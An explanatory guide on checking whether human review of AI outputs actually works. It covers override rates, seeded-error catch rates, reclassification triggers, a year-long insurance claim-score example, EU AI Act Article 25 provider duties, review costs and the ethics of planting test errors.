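If a model is right 95% of the time, a perfect reviewer overrides 5% of its outputs. An override rate of 2% could then mean that the reviewer misses most of the errors, or that the model has improved. In general, the override rate is *ec* + (1 − *e*)*n*, where *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* is the catch rate and *n* is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer changes needlessly. Very different offices can get the same result:

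| Outputs that are wrong | Errors caught | Correct outputs changed | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 0% | 5% |
| 5% | 40% | 0% | 2% |
| 2% | 100% | 0% | 2% |
| 5% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The last row describes someone who changes one output in 50 at random.

The office can tell these situations apart if it also measures the catch rate with seeded errors and has a second person check which overrides were justified. If *o* is the override rate, *v* is the share of overrides that were justified, *e* is the model's error rate and *c* is the catch rate, then *ov* = *ec*, so *e* = *ov*/*c*. With an override rate of 2%, all of it justified, and a catch rate of 40%, the model is wrong 5% of the time and 3% of all outputs go out with an error. If the seeded errors are easier to spot than real ones, the office will overestimate its catch rate and underestimate the model's error rate.

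A manager who sees 2% may be tempted to set a target of 5%. Handlers could easily meet it by changing a few commas.

### How many seeded errors to plant

The margin of error for a catch rate *c* is roughly 1.96 × √(*c*(1 − *c*)/*n*), where *n* is now the number of seeded errors. If the true catch rate is 50%, 20 seeded errors give a margin of about 22 points, so the measured rate could easily be anywhere from 28% to 72%. With 100 seeded errors, the margin is about 10 points.

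The formula fails when handlers catch nothing, because it gives a margin of zero. The office can instead calculate the highest catch rate that would still leave a 5% chance of missing all 20. Solving (1 − *c*)²⁰ = 0.05 gives about 14%. Handlers who catch none of 20 could therefore still have a catch rate as high as the 13.6% that Anthropic's testers achieved.

A smaller fall takes more seeded errors to detect. The office would need about 80 seeded errors in each round to have an 80% chance of noticing a fall from 80% to 60%, while 20 would usually be enough to notice a fall from 80% to 35%.

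If the office sends 10,000 letters a year and spreads 100 seeded errors evenly over the year, that comes to about two a week, few enough that handlers won't expect one in every batch. If it planted all 100 in the same week, handlers would notice and read more carefully than usual.

### Events that should trigger reclassification

Some changes shouldn't wait for the next scheduled test. The office should review an output's tier after any of these:

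- **A new reader.** Another team, program or model starts using the output.
- **A removed alternative source.** If a hospital drops the nurse's own assessment at triage, the sepsis score has more influence even though the score is the same.
- **A new threshold.** A cut-off turns a number into an action. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a European think tank on regulation, gives the example of a retailer that lowers the shortlist cut-off in its recruitment software. The retailer uses the vendor's own settings page, so the risk may change without any change to the code or training data.
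- **A staff cut.** Fewer reviewers have less time for each output. CERRE's list of changes that can affect a system's risk includes changes to human oversight as well as to software.
- **A model change,** including one further up the chain. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital's surgical risk score sets how sensitive a ward alarm is for each patient. An update makes the score more accurate for elderly patients, but the alarm may then work less well, although nobody has touched it.
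- **A standing permission.** Someone clicks "don't ask again", and a step that needed approval no longer does.

The people who make these changes often don't think of them as changes to an AI system. A finance manager who stops paying for surveyors, for example, may see it only as cutting costs. The office could therefore add a question to its ordinary budget and staffing forms asking whether the change will lead anyone to rely more on an AI output.

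Each change may also seem too small to matter. CERRE suggests that regulators consider periodic checks on whether a series of minor updates adds up to a major one. The office can do the same by comparing this year's use with the original classification rather than with last month's use.

### One score over a year

Suppose the insurance office introduces its claim score in January, when eight handlers together decide 240 claims a day. No one reviews the classification until December.

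| Month | Change | Tier in practice |
|---|---|---|
| January | Handlers see the score beside the claim file | Advisory |
| March | The letter-writing prompt starts using the score | Handlers' screen: advisory. Letters: drafted then reviewed |
| May | The office stops sending surveyors to claims under £1,000 | Unchanged, but the score has more influence |
| July | Two handlers leave and the office doesn't replace them | Handlers' screen: automatic for many low-scoring claims |
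| September | The payment system starts paying claims under £200 that score 80 or more | Payments: automatic |
| October | The vendor replaces the model, and scores rise slightly | Unchanged, but the payment rule now covers more claims |
| November | A handler lets the agent send refusals for claims scoring under 20 without asking | Those letters: automatic |

The score was first used for more than advice in March, when it began to shape finished letters. That change was easy to see, and the letters fit a suitable tier because the handler signed them. On the handlers' own screen, the score left the advisory tier in July, although no one had changed any software.

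Before July, each handler had 30 claims a day. Reading them took six hours of a seven-hour day, at 12 minutes a file. From July, each had 40 claims, which would have taken eight hours. The handlers couldn't read every file, so they stopped opening the ones where a low score seemed enough to decide the claim. They still clicked "refuse" on those claims, but no longer weighed the score with other evidence. The office could have predicted this change from the staffing plan alone.

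Access logs would have shown the changes in March and September, but not the one in July. The override rate might have fallen from 5% to 3%, which a manager could take as a sign that the model had improved. Seeded errors would have given much clearer evidence. If handlers caught 16 of 20 in June and seven of 20 in August, a gap that large would occur by chance about once in 100 times.

### When a new use makes the user a provider

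In the EU, a change of use can also change who is legally responsible for a system. The AI Act puts most duties for high-risk systems on the provider. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a company that uses or resells a system takes on the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk
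- changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk

A modification is substantial if the provider's original assessment didn't plan for it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose for which the system was assessed. Anyone who becomes a provider by one of the last two routes must make sure the system is assessed against those requirements.

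The original provider is then no longer the provider of that specific system, but it must help the new provider by sharing technical documentation, explaining known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, added breaches of these duties to the offences that can lead to fines. But the original provider does not have to give this help if it clearly specified that its system was not to become high-risk. A company that ignored such a clause could have all the duties of a provider without the documents it needs to meet them. CERRE notes that a separate duty on suppliers might still apply, but the Act leaves this unclear.

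The law firm William Fry reads the European Commission's draft guidelines as leaving systems used only for claims management outside the high-risk insurance category. On that reading, none of the changes to the household claim score would trigger Article 25. But if the office adapted the scoring model to set health insurance premiums in Ireland, it would become the provider. Restoring human review wouldn't undo this, because human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk under the draft guidelines, according to another law firm, Arthur Cox.

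The rule is harder to apply when nobody decides to change the purpose. CERRE describes a company that licenses a general-purpose assistant for all its employees. Human resources staff start using it to summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare candidates. CERRE considers it unclear whether this makes the company a provider. A low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers, while a high one would let companies use AI to assess candidates without meeting the high-risk rules. Agents add to the problem because they may start doing high-risk work as part of a broader task without anyone choosing that use.

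The European Commission was preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 when it published its draft in May. CERRE wants the definition of a substantial modification to exclude routine updates. Companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from that reading, gave support or input to CERRE's project, though CERRE says the conclusions are the author's own.

Article 25 and the other high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and health insurance pricing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices. High-risk systems already in use by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A company with an older system should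 therefore keep a record of its design on the date the rules begin, so that it can tell whether later changes are significant.

### Restoring review or accepting automatic use

When the insurance office discovers in December that it has been using outputs without real review, it can decide for each kind of output whether to restore the review or accept that the use is automatic and build safeguards for it.

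Suppose a handler's time costs £25 an hour, so a 12-minute review costs £5. If 2% of small payments are wrong and the average payment is £80, the expected loss is £1.60 per payment, so even a review that caught every error would cost more than it saved. The office can reasonably leave these payments automatic, with the limits, holds and sampling described earlier.

Refusals are different because, if 2% are wrong and each wrongful refusal costs a policyholder £3,000, the expected harm is £60 a refusal. Reviewing a refusal is worth £5 if review prevents more than one in 12 wrongful refusals, provided handlers don't introduce many mistakes of their own. There may also be a legal reason to restore review, because refusals that nobody really reviews may count as automated decisions.

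The six remaining handlers have 42 working hours a day between them, and reading all 240 files would take 48. The office could hire a seventh handler, or have the current staff read the low-scoring claims in full and spend less time on the rest. If 60 claims a day score low, reading those files takes 12 hours and leaves ten minutes for each of the others.

Telling handlers to read more carefully doesn't restore review. The office should keep the refusals under the controls for automatic output until a new round of seeded errors shows that handlers are catching mistakes again. It can also drop a use altogether, for example by revoking the agent's permission to send refusals.

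The office also has to deal with the refusals it has already sent. It could start by rereading a random sample of 300 low-scoring claims refused since July, which would take about 60 hours. If many of those refusals were wrong, it should reopen the rest.

### The ethics of seeded errors

Seeding errors deceives colleagues, and the results can hurt them. Mitchell and colleagues describe this kind of monitoring as workplace surveillance and warn that an employer could reuse the data to evaluate staff. They also cite Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. Handlers who fear the test may learn to recognise planted claims without getting better at finding real mistakes.

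The office can reduce the deception by telling handlers in advance that it plants errors, and why, without saying which claims are false. The warning may make handlers more alert and slightly inflate the catch rate, but keeping their trust is worth that. The office should use invented policyholders so that no customer's record contains a false claim. In a hospital emergency department, a planted case would take time from real patients, so it is better to run the test on past cases outside the live queue.

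The office should normally report results for the team rather than for each handler. If six handlers share 100 seeded errors, each sees about 17, which is too few to rank them fairly. Someone who misses all 17 almost certainly has a catch rate below about 16%, and the office can't ignore that. But the cause may be the workload, as it was in July, when a careful handler couldn't have read every file. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to missed errors with a break, a change of duties or retraining. The office should agree on such responses with its staff before the first test, and rule out using the results for pay or discipline.

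### What a small organisation can do

An insurance broker with three employees and 400 AI-drafted letters a year can't run the full routine. If it added 100 letters with planted errors, they would make up a fifth of the letters its staff read.

But a broker can learn something from five test letters. If its reviewers really caught 80% of errors, the chance of missing all five would be about one in 3,000, so five misses would be enough to reject the assumption that review works. Catching all five is less conclusive, because it is still consistent with a true catch rate of about 55%. Several brokers could also share a set of test letters through a trade association instead of each writing its own.

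The other tests also have versions that take less work. Three people can update a flow map in a short conversation. An outage at the vendor serves as an unplanned withdrawal test, and the broker only has to write down what stopped working. The broker can check whether review is possible at all by multiplying the number of letters by the time it takes to read each one.

The European Union has extended a simplified form of quality management from the smallest providers of high-risk systems to all small and medium-sized ones. A broker of that size that became a provider under Article 25 could use it, but would still have to meet the other requirements. A broker that can't test its review of ordinary letters at all should assume that the review catches nothing and choose its other controls accordingly.
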